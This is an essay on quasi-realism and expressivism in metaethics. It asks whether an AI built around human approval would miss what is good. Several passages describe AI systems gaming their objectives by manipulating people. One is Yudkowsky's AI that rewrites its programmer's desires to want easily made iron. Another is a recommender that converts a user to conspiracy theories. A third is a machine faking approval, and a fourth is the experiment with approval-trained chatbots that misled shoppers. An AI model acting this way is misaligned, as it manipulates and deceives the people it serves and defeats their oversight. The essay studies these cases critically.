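# Quasi-realism and whether good things would stay good if we approved of different things

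## What is quasi-realism?

Quasi-realism is a programme in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are, what they mean and whether anyone can know them to be correct. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn named it in the early 1980s, and the American philosopher Allan Gibbard is its other main proponent. Both start from the idea that someone who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude towards the act rather than describing a moral feature of it. They then try to show that a person who accepts this idea can still talk about morality as most people do, saying that some moral views are true, that people make moral mistakes, and that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

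The last of these claims is hard to reconcile with the starting point, as a puzzle about artificial intelligence shows. Suppose engineers build a perfect model of human approval, which predicts how people would feel about any act or outcome. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or feels, can still worry about this model, because people might approve of the wrong things. Someone who rejects moral realism seems to have no reason to worry, because if there are no moral facts beyond our attitudes, a perfect model of our attitudes appears to leave nothing out.

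Versions of this thought already appear in writing about AI. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) asks why anyone would need a machine to give moral advice if human attitudes already ground morality. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025), suggests that training an AI to serve human interests may push the AI towards a strong form of moral anti-realism, because that position fits best with being sure that alignment with humans is right.

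Many people still have this worry. Alignment strategies tend to assume that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values, but philosophers increasingly doubt this, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Dale and Saad go further in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, arguing from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Realists can easily share these doubts, but whether non-realists can do so depends on exactly what they deny, which varies a good deal among them.

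### Four accounts of one sentence

A moral realist takes the sentence "cruelty is wrong" to describe a fact about cruelty. In Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* (2023), a short conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, the realist compares wrongness to a notice that hangs on an act and forbids it, and that no human put there. Some realists identify moral properties with natural ones, so that goodness might be the creation of happiness, while others think moral properties are something further. On either view, a population that came to approve of cruelty would be making a mistake.

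A subjectivist takes "cruelty is wrong" to report that the speaker, or the speaker's group, disapproves of cruelty. The sentence is true if that disapproval exists. If the whole group came to approve of cruelty, the sentence would be false when a member said it.

Response-dependent views also tie wrongness to attitudes, but less directly. On these views, to call cruelty wrong is to say that it has the power to provoke disapproval in certain people under stated conditions, much as one might take "red" to mean having the power to look a certain way to normal viewers in daylight. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* (2015), describes a woman who sees two youths hurting a cat and calls it impermissible. She may be asserting that the act has the power to prompt a certain emotional response in her, or in some person in specified ideal circumstances.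 This leaves more room for error than plain subjectivism, since a badly informed crowd might approve of something that it would condemn under the right conditions. Wrongness still consists in facts about how people would respond, however. Joyce adds that whether such a view counts as realism depends on how one defines independence from our minds.

Expressivists think that someone who says "cruelty is wrong" is voicing disapproval of cruelty, not reporting that anyone disapproves or describing a moral fact. The other three accounts make the sentence's truth depend, respectively, on a fact about cruelty, a fact about the speaker or the group, and a fact about what certain people would feel. Expressivism explains what people do when they call something wrong, but it gives no condition for the sentence's truth and leaves open which things are wrong.

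### Reporting an attitude and expressing one

Subjectivism and expressivism are easy to confuse because both centre on attitudes. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer distinguished them in chapter 6 of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) using the example of boredom. A man who says that he is bored makes a statement about himself, which is true or false. If he instead shows his boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about something else, he expresses it without making any statement about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* draws the same distinction between saying that one dislikes something and booing it.

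Subjectivists and Ayer disagree about what counts as contradicting a moral claim. Suppose a woman says that tolerance is a virtue and her brother answers, "You don't approve of it." If the subjectivist is right, he has contradicted her, because she was talking about her own approval. Ayer thought he had not, because she was expressing her feelings rather than describing them. On his view, the brother's reply might show that she is insincere, but it doesn't contradict her, just as no fact about a football fan's psychology could contradict his boo.

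Ayer's second argument against subjectivism matters more for the puzzle. A person can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right, or that he has sometimes approved of what was bad. If "right" meant "generally approved of", the first remark would be a contradiction, like saying that some bachelors are married. So the subjectivist is wrong about what people mean. An expressivist avoids this objection because she doesn't equate being right with being approved of.

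The machine's perfect model of approval contains the answer to every question of the form "do people approve of this?" For a subjectivist who ties wrongness to the group's attitudes, those answers are the whole of moral truth, while for an expressivist they are psychology. A person could learn all of them and still face the moral question of what to admire, condemn and do, because knowing what people admire does not answer it. This would be true even if the machine had itself changed what people want.

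Ayer could make little of this advantage, because he also concluded that moral judgments have no validity of any kind, that they are neither true nor false, and that two people who disagree about whether thrift is a virtue do not really contradict each other. Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) remarks that old-fashioned expressivism of this sort is easy to tell apart from realism, since its defenders reject the sentence "it is true that eating people is wrong". Anyone who rejects that sentence has little basis for complaining that a machine has got morality wrong.

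### The Frege-Geach problem

Expressivists also faced a technical difficulty with conditionals. Someone who says "if cruelty is wrong, then paying others to be cruel is wrong" may have no view about cruelty, and so need not be voicing disapproval of it. Yet "cruelty is wrong" must mean the same inside the conditional as it does alone, because anyone who accepts both sentences can validly conclude that paying others to be cruel is wrong. An expressivist who explains the meaning of "wrong" by the disapproval it expresses therefore needs a further account of the conditional, which can't be read as "if boo to cruelty, then boo to paying for it" because that is ungrammatical. Peter Geach pressed this objection in 1965, building on Gottlob Frege's point that a sentence can keep its content when nobody asserts it.

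Much if not all of the recent innovation in this family of theories comes from attempts to answer Geach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*.

### Blackburn's project

*Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy* (Dall'Agnol, 2002) records Blackburn's account of how the programme began. By about 1970, he recalls, philosophers of Ayer's persuasion were in retreat, largely because of Geach. In 1977 John Mackie proposed that they were right that there are no moral facts but wrong about moral language, which he thought presupposes such facts and so is full of mistakes. This view is called the error theory. Blackburn sympathised with Mackie's denial of moral facts, but he thought that ordinary moral talk was in perfect order and that the mistake lay with philosophers who demanded some Platonic fact to stand behind it. He calls his position "quasi-realism"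 because it holds that people talk as if there were a moral reality and are fully entitled to do so.

Quasi-realism is the attempt to show that expressivists, with their slender resources, are entitled to the features of moral language that "tempt people to realism". This definition comes from Simon Blackburn's *Spreading the Word* (1984), the classic statement of the view, and is quoted by Köhler (2021) in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*. In *Blackburn's Wittgenstein*, Hossein Khani traces the underlying picture to David Hume. People react to the world with sentiments, then speak as though the world contained properties corresponding to them. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, recommends the sixth chapter of *Spreading the Word* as the best introduction.

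Blackburn aims to end up sounding like a realist, but he starts from attitudes, partly because he finds them easier to explain. The expressivist in his dialogue asks what kind of existence moral demands could have, and why anyone should care about them. Moral feelings pose no such problem, since one can sketch how they evolved by helping people to cooperate and trust one another. Another reason concerns the rule that two acts alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. A realist who thinks of wrongness as an extra property has to explain why an act on Monday could not have it while an identical act on Tuesday lacked it. In the interview with Dall'Agnol, Blackburn gives a practical explanation of the rule. He says that someone whose moral verdicts did not depend on the natural facts would be a nuisance in any discussion of what to do, and would not really be taking part in it.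 He grants that some realists may have an explanation too, but asks what drawbacks it has.

In *Essays in Quasi-Realism* (1993) Blackburn distinguished two routes to realist-sounding talk. On the slow track, as Joyce describes it, the quasi-realist takes the suspicious constructions one at a time, starting with conditionals, and shows how each could work if moral sentences express attitudes. People care whether their related attitudes fit together. In Blackburn's view, a politician who refuses to lie but cheerfully breaks promises has attitudes that don't fit together, and we can point this out by saying "if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises". To answer Geach fully, Blackburn had to build a logic of attitudes that mirrors ordinary logic, and he concedes that this work proved controversial. The fast track starts from the notion of truth. *Ruling Passions* (1998) widened the project into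 a general theory of practical reasoning and gave more space to what separates a moral attitude from a mere dislike. Someone who hates spinach does not usually mind if others eat it, but someone who condemns cruelty also condemns those who tolerate it.

Gibbard developed a similar view more systematically. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the basic attitude is acceptance of norms, which are rules that sort actions into the forbidden, the permitted and the required. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), it is closer to planning. He explains the content of a moral judgment by what it rules out. Judging an act permissible rules out every combination of a description of the act and a set of norms that forbids acts of that description. This helps explain how a person can accept "If cruelty is wrong, so is paying for it" without having decided whether cruelty is wrong. Accepting the conditional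 rules out any set of norms that forbids the cruelty and allows the payment.

### Minimalism about truth

The fast track depends on minimalism about truth, the view that saying "it is true that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to "cruelty is wrong". Both sentences express the same disapproval. The word "true" is still useful because it lets people endorse claims they cannot repeat, as in "everything she said yesterday was true", but it does not stand for a relation between a moral sentence and a moral part of reality. If this is right, an expressivist can call moral judgments true without taking on any further commitments, and can also say that it is a fact that cruelty is wrong, or that wrongness is a feature of cruelty.

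Blackburn uses the point against relativists as well as realists. Suppose someone decides that people must give a tenth of their income to charity. In doing so, she settles what she thinks is true, and Blackburn sees no further question about truth. The person also need not say that those who disagree have their own truth. If she is settled in her view, she thinks they are wrong. But she need not suppose that deciding made her view true.

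He treats knowledge in the same practical way, holding that to claim knowledge is, among other things, to signal that the matter is closed. He believes there should be a minimum wage, but he told Dall'Agnol that he would not claim to know it, because an economist might change his mind. He does claim to know that one should not be unkind to children, because he cannot imagine any argument that would change his mind about that.

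If every meaningful statement can be true in the minimal sense, it is hard to say how describing the world differs from voicing an attitude. Philosophers debated this problem in four articles in the journal *Analysis* in 1994. Blackburn's answer is that an expressivist can be minimal about truth but must keep a more substantial notion of representation. Our use of words like "square" has to match how things are, while moral words work more like plans and intentions, which people use to change how things are. This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on a notion of representation that Blackburn described in the same interview as still work in progress.

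### Moral claims and claims about morality

"Cruelty is wrong" is a first-order claim, made within morality. "Moral judgments express attitudes" is a metaethical claim, about the nature of moral judgments, and someone can accept it whatever they think of cruelty. Ayer separated the two kinds of claim so sharply that he thought a strictly philosophical treatise on ethics should contain no moral pronouncements.

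"There are moral facts that are independent of what we think or feel" sounds like a metaethical claim, and realists normally mean it as one. Quasi-realists think that ordinary people use it to make a moral claim, that what is right or wrong does not vary with our opinions. Köhler argues that "quasi-realism" therefore covers two tasks that its defenders have often blurred. The first is to show that such a sentence makes sense when an expressivist says it, which is a task for metaethics. The second is to show that the sentence is true, which he leaves to ordinary moral argument.

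The puzzle's premise, that there are no moral facts beyond our attitudes, can be read in the same two ways. As metaethics, it may mean only that moral judgments express attitudes and do not describe a separate moral reality, which an expressivist accepts. As a first-order claim, it means that whatever we approve of is good, which an expressivist need not believe. The machine leaves nothing out only on the second reading. Critics suspect that the two readings cannot be kept separate, and that an expressivist who denies the second is either relying on realist assumptions or claiming less than she seems to.

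Can someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes also seriously hold that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it? If so, does that entitle them to worry that an AI aimed at human approval would miss what is good?

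## What goes wrong if a machine is aimed at our approval?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, gave an example of the worry about approval in a 2008 blog post, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. To explain what he thinks "right" means, he described an AI that goes badly wrong. Its designers tell it to do what its programmer wants. The AI is an expected utility maximiser, which means it gives a number (a utility) to each way the world could turn out and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

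### An AI that does what its programmer wants

In the example, the AI gives credit for an outcome only when the programmer wants something and that thing exists. The programmer starts with a weak desire for X, which is hard to obtain. Y is easy to make, and Yudkowsky suggests it might be iron atoms. He gives four utilities.

| What the programmer wants | What exists | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | +20 |
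| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | +60 |

The numbers fit a simple rule: count the units of whatever the programmer currently wants, and double the total if the desire is strong.

If the AI leaves the programmer alone and makes X, it scores 20. If it leaves him alone and makes Y, it scores nothing, because he doesn't want Y. Changing him to want Y while only X exists also scores nothing. The AI therefore changes him and makes Y as well, which scores 60. The rule also sets no upper limit on the amount of Y worth making, which is why Yudkowsky says this design destroys the world.

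The designers meant the programmer's desires to guide the AI. In the table, though, his desires are one more feature of the world that the AI can alter, and altering them carries no penalty. The programmer presumably doesn't want anyone to rewrite his desires, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how little such an objection can count for. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them but would want them if he became a believer. The first showing scores −100 because Bob objects to it, and each later showing scores +100 because by then he approves. An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise clicks over time pursue something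 close to this objective.

### Why the obvious repairs fail

An engineer might cap the utility, or have the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. The AI could then no longer gain the 60 points, but it would still prefer whichever goal it was more likely to achieve. If it could obtain X nine times out of ten and iron almost every time, it would do better by changing the programmer to want iron.

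If the AI were forbidden to change the programmer at all, it could not say anything to him, because talking to someone changes them. Forbidding only particular methods, such as drugs or surgery, leaves the AI with an incentive to change him, and an AI cleverer than its designers would look for methods they had not thought to forbid. Yudkowsky concludes that designers can't patch this kind of design, because the flaw is in the AI's goal.

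Readers of the post suggested another repair, which is to define the programmer's wants as the ones he had before anyone switched the AI on. This removes the reward for making him want iron, so Yudkowsky's conclusion looks too strong as he states it. But freezing his wants at that point causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the AI would likewise work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count when preferences change, and find that each either rewards some objectionable influence or makes the AI so cautious that in many settings it would do nothing.

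They also observe that the mathematics doesn't determine which of Bob's states to trust. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with, say, exercise, which Bob dreads and then comes to love, the numbers would stay the same, but many people would welcome the influence. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to judge which change in Bob is for the better, and a record of what Bob approves of at each moment does not contain that judgment.

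### The two calculators

Yudkowsky thinks that the design gives the AI the wrong question to answer, and he explains this with two calculators. Someone presses 2, + and 3 on each. The ordinary calculator computes the answer to "what is 2 + 3?", so if a faulty circuit makes it display 6, it has made a mistake. The peculiar calculator computes the answer to "what will I output?". Whatever it displays is correct, whether 6 or 400, so it can't make a mistake and nobody could learn arithmetic from it.

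The AI in the example resembles the peculiar calculator, since it can make any outcome count as a success by changing what the programmer wants. Yudkowsky thinks that people resemble the ordinary one. Someone who wonders whether to give up her job to look after her father is asking what will happen to him, herself and her children. She isn't trying to predict her own decision. If she were, she could not decide wrongly. Yudkowsky adds that if we really thought a future was good whenever we had what we wanted, we would be glad for someone to make us want something easy to get.

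One reader doubted this last claim, since people study ascetic philosophies in order to want less, and few would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another replied that such people change only what they want as a means, not their deeper aims. The design fails either way, because the ascetic has a reason for wanting less, such as freedom from anxiety, and would not accept just any change that made her easier to satisfy.

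Yudkowsky holds that the word "right" names a fixed question, whose full content nobody can write down. It includes how to save the people we love from harm, how everyone can have more fun, and about a thousand other things. Saying that I should do something means that doing it answers this question. He was correcting the moral philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised him as saying that "I should do it" means "I would try to do it if I were fully informed". In Yudkowsky's view, that summary turns a question about the world into a question about the speaker. Asking what is right can't be the same as asking how to get whatever one wants, because "merely wanting something doesn't make it right".

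Ord pressed Yudkowsky on where the question comes from. He imagined a woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present values and her openness to such arguments, so changing her mind in response to them would be progress. A drug with the same effect would not be an argument, and she could reject it on moral grounds. Several readers objected that morality is still up to us if the question comes from human psychology. Few of them disputed that the AI in the example goes wrong, which is a separate issue from whether Yudkowsky's view makes goodness depend on our actual attitudes.

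### Approval and the things people approve of

Even on Yudkowsky's view, an AI would have to study people, because nobody can write out the question in full and the only copy is in human minds. It matters how the AI uses what it learns. Suppose a water company's AI has learned that residents want clean drinking water. It could adopt the objective that residents approve of their water, or the objective that the water contains no lead. As long as replacing the pipes is the only way to satisfy the residents, both objectives lead to the same behaviour. But it may become cheaper to persuade the residents that leaded water is fine, or to alter them until they like it. An AI that aims at their approval will then do so, while one that aims at clean water will still have to replace the pipes.

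Both AIs could use the same perfect model of the residents. The AI that aims at clean water uses the residents' attitudes as evidence about what to do, and once it has that evidence it has no reason to tamper with them. The AI that aims at approval does have a reason, because its goal is to produce approving attitudes.

Some designs fall between the two. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, describes several in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. In one, the AI scores a plan by its current estimate of what people want, rather than by how they will react afterward. A plan to make the residents like lead would then score badly, because the residents don't want that now. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, but the designers still have to define how much a person likes a plan, and Demski thinks the AI can usually manipulate whatever definition they choose. In another design,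 the AI takes whichever single action its supervisor would approve of, without planning ahead to raise approval overall. The designers must then trust the AI's model of the supervisor's judgment, and the AI has to compete with others that do plan ahead.

It may also be hard to teach an AI to aim at the thing itself. Demski's example is an AI that learns what building a bridge is from cases that people have labelled. "What people label as building a bridge" fits those labels at least as well as "building a bridge" does, because it also matches any mistakes people made. More examples don't help, since people would have to label the same case both ways to separate the two ideas. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases instead, including worlds where a bridge would still be a bridge though no one was there to judge it. This is much like asking whether cruelty would still be wrong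 in a world where everyone approved of it.

Adding approval as a safeguard can bring back the same difficulty. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and make it their goal. He later added that people's expressions of agreement should correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that a powerful enough machine would manufacture easily made imitations of programmers agreeing that hydrogen atoms are happiness.

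Aiming an AI at the things people care about doesn't guarantee a good result either. The AI may misunderstand what those things are, or people may care about the wrong things, as moral realists fear.

### What happens with today's methods

These examples concern machines that can rewrite minds, but an experiment with ordinary chatbots found a milder version of the problem. Developers commonly train chatbots by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model to advise shoppers, with a larger model as the rater. It rated the first version's advice straight after the conversation, and the second's only after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. Each shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the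 chatbot to learn about the products. Straight after the conversation, shoppers gave the first version an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The rate of regret was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. The researchers also scored each shopper's result, with −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Shoppers averaged −0.16 with the first version and 0.43 with the second.

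So people can approve of advice that serves them badly, and training on their immediate approval can make such advice more common. It is less clear how common it is in practice, because the raters in training were simulations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

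We can also learn less about goodness from the experiment than it may seem. The researchers set the requirements in advance, so no one's wants changed. The chatbot misled people about the products, and they withdrew their approval when they found out. In effect, Liang and colleagues compared uninformed approval with better-informed approval. Someone who thinks that goodness is just what informed people would approve of can accept all the study's results. To test whether informed people might approve of something bad, researchers would need a measure of goodness that did not rely on anyone's approval, and it's hard to see what that would be.

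### If we came to approve of Y

Yudkowsky's programmer is worse off than the shoppers, because more information would not help him. After the AI has changed him, he knows he is looking at iron atoms and strongly wants them. If wanting something made it good, he would be getting something better than he had before.

Tom McCabe, one of the post's readers, raised a harsher case, in which someone reprograms everybody, including the victims, to like murder. He asked whether an AI should then follow people's old preferences or their new ones. Another reader answered that he disapproved of murder, and so would want the AI to change everyone back. McCabe warned him that a visitor from 1800 might dismiss arguments against slavery in the same way. The warning has some force, because people who treat every change in their attitudes as corruption can never learn anything about morality.

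Yudkowsky distinguishes changes in a person's values by how they come about. Learning a fact or hearing a good argument can improve someone's values. But if an AI rewrites a person's brain against his wishes, Yudkowsky says, it has harmed him, and something other than "should" now directs his actions. Yudkowsky makes this moral judgment by his own current values, and the changed person might well reject it.

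Both can agree that the changed programmer would call the iron good. But they disagree about whether Y would be good if an AI changed us so that we approved of Y, and the example depends on that question.

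## What does it mean to say that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it?

People tend to insist that the same things would still have been right and wrong if our moral feelings had been different. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* treats this conviction as a problem for anyone who thinks that moral truths depend on our emotional responses. Blackburn explains moral thinking by our emotional responses, but he shares the conviction. He thinks he is entitled to it because, in his view, "cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" is a moral judgment, which an expressivist can make like any other.

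### Blackburn's argument in four steps

Blackburn usually discusses the example of kicking dogs. He faces a question that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*: is it wrong to kick dogs because we disapprove of it, or do we disapprove of it because it is wrong? Expressivists seem bound to give the first answer, since their theory starts from our disapproval. In *Quasi-Dependence*, Berker (2020) divides Blackburn's way of avoiding that answer into four steps and notes that Gibbard and most other quasi-realists avoid it the same way.

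Blackburn wants to reject the claim that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it. He takes this to mean the same as "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". The second claim is a counterfactual, a conditional about how things would be if something were different, and it is easier to handle because we can test it by imagining the case. Berker rejects treating the two claims as equivalent, arguing that two things can vary together without one depending on the other.

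Blackburn then asks what attitude a person expresses by asserting the counterfactual. He relies on the idea of a sensibility, a person's settled way of forming moral attitudes, which he pictures as a function that takes in beliefs about a situation and produces attitudes. Someone who asserts the counterfactual endorses a sensibility that takes in beliefs about what people feel and produces a verdict on kicking dogs.

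The third step is that someone who denies the counterfactual expresses her rejection of that kind of sensibility. Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, points out that rejecting an attitude is more than lacking it. An agnostic lacks belief in God, but an atheist rejects it and is ready to argue with believers. Similarly, someone who has never wondered why kicking dogs is wrong has no view about the counterfactual, while someone who denies the counterfactual opposes anyone who would let popular feeling settle whether it is wrong.

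Blackburn doesn't think popular feeling should settle whether people may kick dogs, so he denies that kicking them would be permissible if we approved of it. Expressivism allows him to say this, because it doesn't tell people which moral judgments to make. According to Sinclair, Blackburn has called the opposite view absurd and immodest, and has said that it involves a sensibility that "nice people" would not endorse. He means these as moral criticisms. "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing," he wrote in *Essays in Quasi-Realism*. Many philosophers disagree. Sun (2022), for example, argues in *Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* that most of us take such claims to be about the nature of morality.

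### Two people judge the same world

Suppose two people both condemn kicking dogs. One disapproves of any act she believes causes an animal needless pain. The other is a conformist who finds out what his group approves of and repeats its verdict. Here is what each would say about four imagined worlds.

| The imagined world | The person who responds to pain | The conformist |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking hurts dogs, and everyone condemns it | Wrong | Wrong |
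| Kicking hurts dogs, and everyone enjoys it | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Dogs feel nothing, and everyone enjoys kicking them | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Dogs feel nothing, and everyone condemns kicking them | Not wrong | Wrong |

Suppose one person thinks kicking dogs is wrong because it hurts them, and another thinks it is wrong because people disapprove of it. They agree about a world where kicking hurts dogs and everyone condemns it. They disagree about a world where kicking hurts dogs and everyone enjoys it, because only the first person still thinks it is wrong there. Similarly, an AI that aims at clean water and an AI that aims at residents' approval of their water behave identically until it becomes easier to change what residents approve of than to change the pipes.

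When Blackburn says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it, he is judging that world with the attitudes he has now. The dog would suffer just as much there, so he disapproves just as much. He doesn't first adopt the feelings of the people he is imagining. If he did, he would only learn what they would say, which nobody disputes. Similarly, a historian can describe the Romans in English even though they spoke Latin.

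Two sentences are easy to confuse. "If we all enjoyed kicking dogs, we wouldn't call it wrong" is a plausible prediction about our psychology. Expressivists can easily explain it, since they think moral judgments express our attitudes and would change with them. "If we all enjoyed kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong" is a moral claim, and the prediction doesn't support it. Sinclair says that expressivists have a theory of judgement, not of value. If he became enthusiastic about torture, he says, he might declare it right, but the declaration would be misguided because torture would still cause the same pain.

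Blackburn makes the same point about parents. A parent who feels nothing for a child is more likely to neglect it, and a society without our feelings about neglect would not condemn the parent. But the parent still has a duty to look after the child, because the duty comes from the child's needs, just as a debtor still owes money after he stops caring about the debt. Blackburn adds that if people admired one another for neglecting their children, he would think that worse than neglect alone.

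People who enjoy kicking dogs could fill in the table too. If they don't object to a dog's pain, they will say that kicking dogs is fine in every row, and they can add that it would be fine even if everyone condemned it. So being able to make such a claim is no evidence that one's morality is correct. The four steps explain what both sides mean, but to decide which side is right, we would have to argue about whether a dog's pain makes kicking it wrong.

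### Why not be a conformist?

Blackburn rejects the conformist's sensibility on moral grounds. The conformist attends to the wrong thing, since kicking a dog is bad because of what happens to the dog.

Sinclair adds a reason that doesn't depend on moral distaste. He thinks the function of moral talk is to coordinate people's attitudes and actions, and he imagines two speakers, Freddy and Faye, who each have a word for expressing disapproval. Freddy thinks his word applies to an act just when he applies it. If someone asks him why kicking dogs deserves the word, he can only reply that he thinks it does or that he disapproves, which gives no one else a reason to disapprove. His use of the word could also change from day to day with his attitudes. Faye thinks her word applies because of something about the act. She can answer that kicking hurts the dog, which explains her own attitude and might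 persuade someone else to share it. Sinclair concludes that Freddy's word can't serve as a moral word, so anyone who makes moral judgments must reject the idea that those judgments make themselves correct.

This works well against Freddy but does less to rule out the conformist. The conformist doesn't treat his own opinion as final, and in a group with stable opinions he could coordinate well with his neighbours. Sinclair accepts something close to this. He considers the view that an act's wrongness depends on whether it makes Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, blush. People could coordinate around Brown's blushes and could misjudge them, so this view doesn't make moral talk impossible. Sinclair says only that it is an implausible moral position. The same seems true of conformism, so the quasi-realist still needs Blackburn's moral criticism.

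### What the conditional means

Blackburn's second and third steps assume that an expressivist can explain what a conditional with a moral clause means. According to Sun, this explanation must imply that anyone who accepts a counterfactual ought to accept its main clause in circumstances where she accepts its if-clause. In the dog example, the if-clause ("if everyone approved of kicking dogs") describes people's psychology, so accepting it means having a belief. The main clause ("it wouldn't be wrong") is moral, so accepting it means having an attitude. The expressivist therefore has to explain how a belief can commit someone to an attitude.

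In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn proposed that conditionals express attitudes towards sensibilities. He adapted an example from Geach, "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong". On this early account, someone who says this disapproves of any sensibility that condemns lying but tolerates getting a little brother to lie.

The early account has difficulty with a woman who condemns lying and accepts that if lying is wrong, so is getting her brother to lie, but sees nothing wrong with getting him to lie. On that account, her fault is having a combination of attitudes that she herself disapproves of. This makes her seem like a smoker who disapproves of smoking, not like someone who contradicts herself by saying that it is raining, that the streets get wet whenever it rains, and that the streets are dry. Sun notes that several critics have questioned whether expressivists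 can call moral arguments logically valid.

Blackburn later came to think that someone who accepts a conditional commits herself to certain combinations of beliefs and attitudes and rules out others. He calls this tying oneself to a tree, because the permitted combinations branch. Sinclair's example is "if it rains, it pours". Someone who asserts this commits herself to believing that it is pouring if she comes to believe that it is raining, and to giving up the belief that it is raining if she rejects the belief that it is pouring. Since people can commit themselves to attitudes as well as beliefs, the same account covers moral conditionals. Someone who says that kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it commits herself to dropping her objection if she finds that nobody disapproves. Someone who denies it refuses that commitment. Sinclair keeps a role for Blackburn's earlier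 idea, since he thinks people accept or refuse the commitment because of the sensibilities they approve of.

The later account gives Blackburn a better reply about the little brother. He says that if the woman takes on a commitment while holding a combination that it rules out, nobody can make sense of what she thinks, and that a logical mistake is a breakdown in understanding of this kind. This reply is more convincing for beliefs than for attitudes, because we often understand people who fail to live up to their own commitments. Berker remarks that counterfactuals with moral clauses are as hard to account for as ordinary conditionals with moral clauses, and that this is why Blackburn's views on both have changed. Expressivists don't need a special theory to explain the mind-independence claim, but their general theory of conditionals has to succeed.

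The claim that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it is slightly stronger than the denial that approval would make it acceptable. A person might make only the weaker claim because she thinks approval settles nothing, and still be undecided about cruelty. Someone who makes the stronger claim also condemns the cruelty in the imagined world. Most people who make the weaker claim would make both.

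### Gibbard's plans

Gibbard reaches the same position in a different way. The basic idea in his theory is that an attitude or action can be warranted. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, he explains that to call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted. He earlier explained such judgments in terms of accepting norms. He called that account a first approximation, but it is enough to explain the claim about cruelty.

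A person can accept a norm and think that it would stop applying if she stopped accepting it. For example, a woman who has resolved to run every morning may think that she would have no reason to run if she had never made the resolution. But people who accept a norm against cruelty usually think that it covers everyone, including themselves if they had grown up to enjoy cruelty. On Gibbard's account, to say that cruelty would be wrong even if we approved of it is to accept a norm against cruelty that applies whether or not we accept it.

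*Thinking How to Live* replaces norms with plans. Berker illustrates the approach with someone who judges that packing now is the thing to do because otherwise she will miss her train. Suppose that in the morning she plans to pack at six, knowing that by then she will be absorbed in a film and will plan to pack at seven. She can predict this change of mind and still plan to pack at six, because her reason is to catch the train. So a person can have a plan for a situation in which she knows she would plan differently.

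Someone who thinks that kicking dogs is wrong can make the same sort of plan. She considers what to do if she came to enjoy it, and she plans not to do it even then, because it would hurt the dog just as much. If she planned instead to do whatever she felt like doing, she would be treating the wrongness of kicking dogs as dependent on her attitudes.

This sort of plan can have a point even though the person who enjoyed kicking dogs would no longer have it. People do make plans against their own future plans, and they can take steps to make them effective, as the film-watcher does if she asks a friend to phone at six. Yudkowsky's programmer could decide now that if a machine ever makes him want iron atoms, nobody should fill the world with iron for that reason, and he could tell his colleagues so. He will have other plans after the machine has changed him, but that doesn't show that his present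 plan was a mistake.

### Why moral principles seem necessary

Blackburn uses a similar idea to explain why some moral principles seem to hold in every situation we could imagine. "Kicking dogs is wrong" doesn't, since it fails in worlds where dogs feel nothing. "It is wrong to cause needless suffering" seems to have no such exceptions, or very few. Realists may explain this by saying that the principle is a necessary truth about wrongness. The quasi-realist's explanation is that we judge every imagined case with the same sensibility. If that sensibility leads us to condemn needless suffering wherever we find it, we will condemn it whatever the people we imagine are like.

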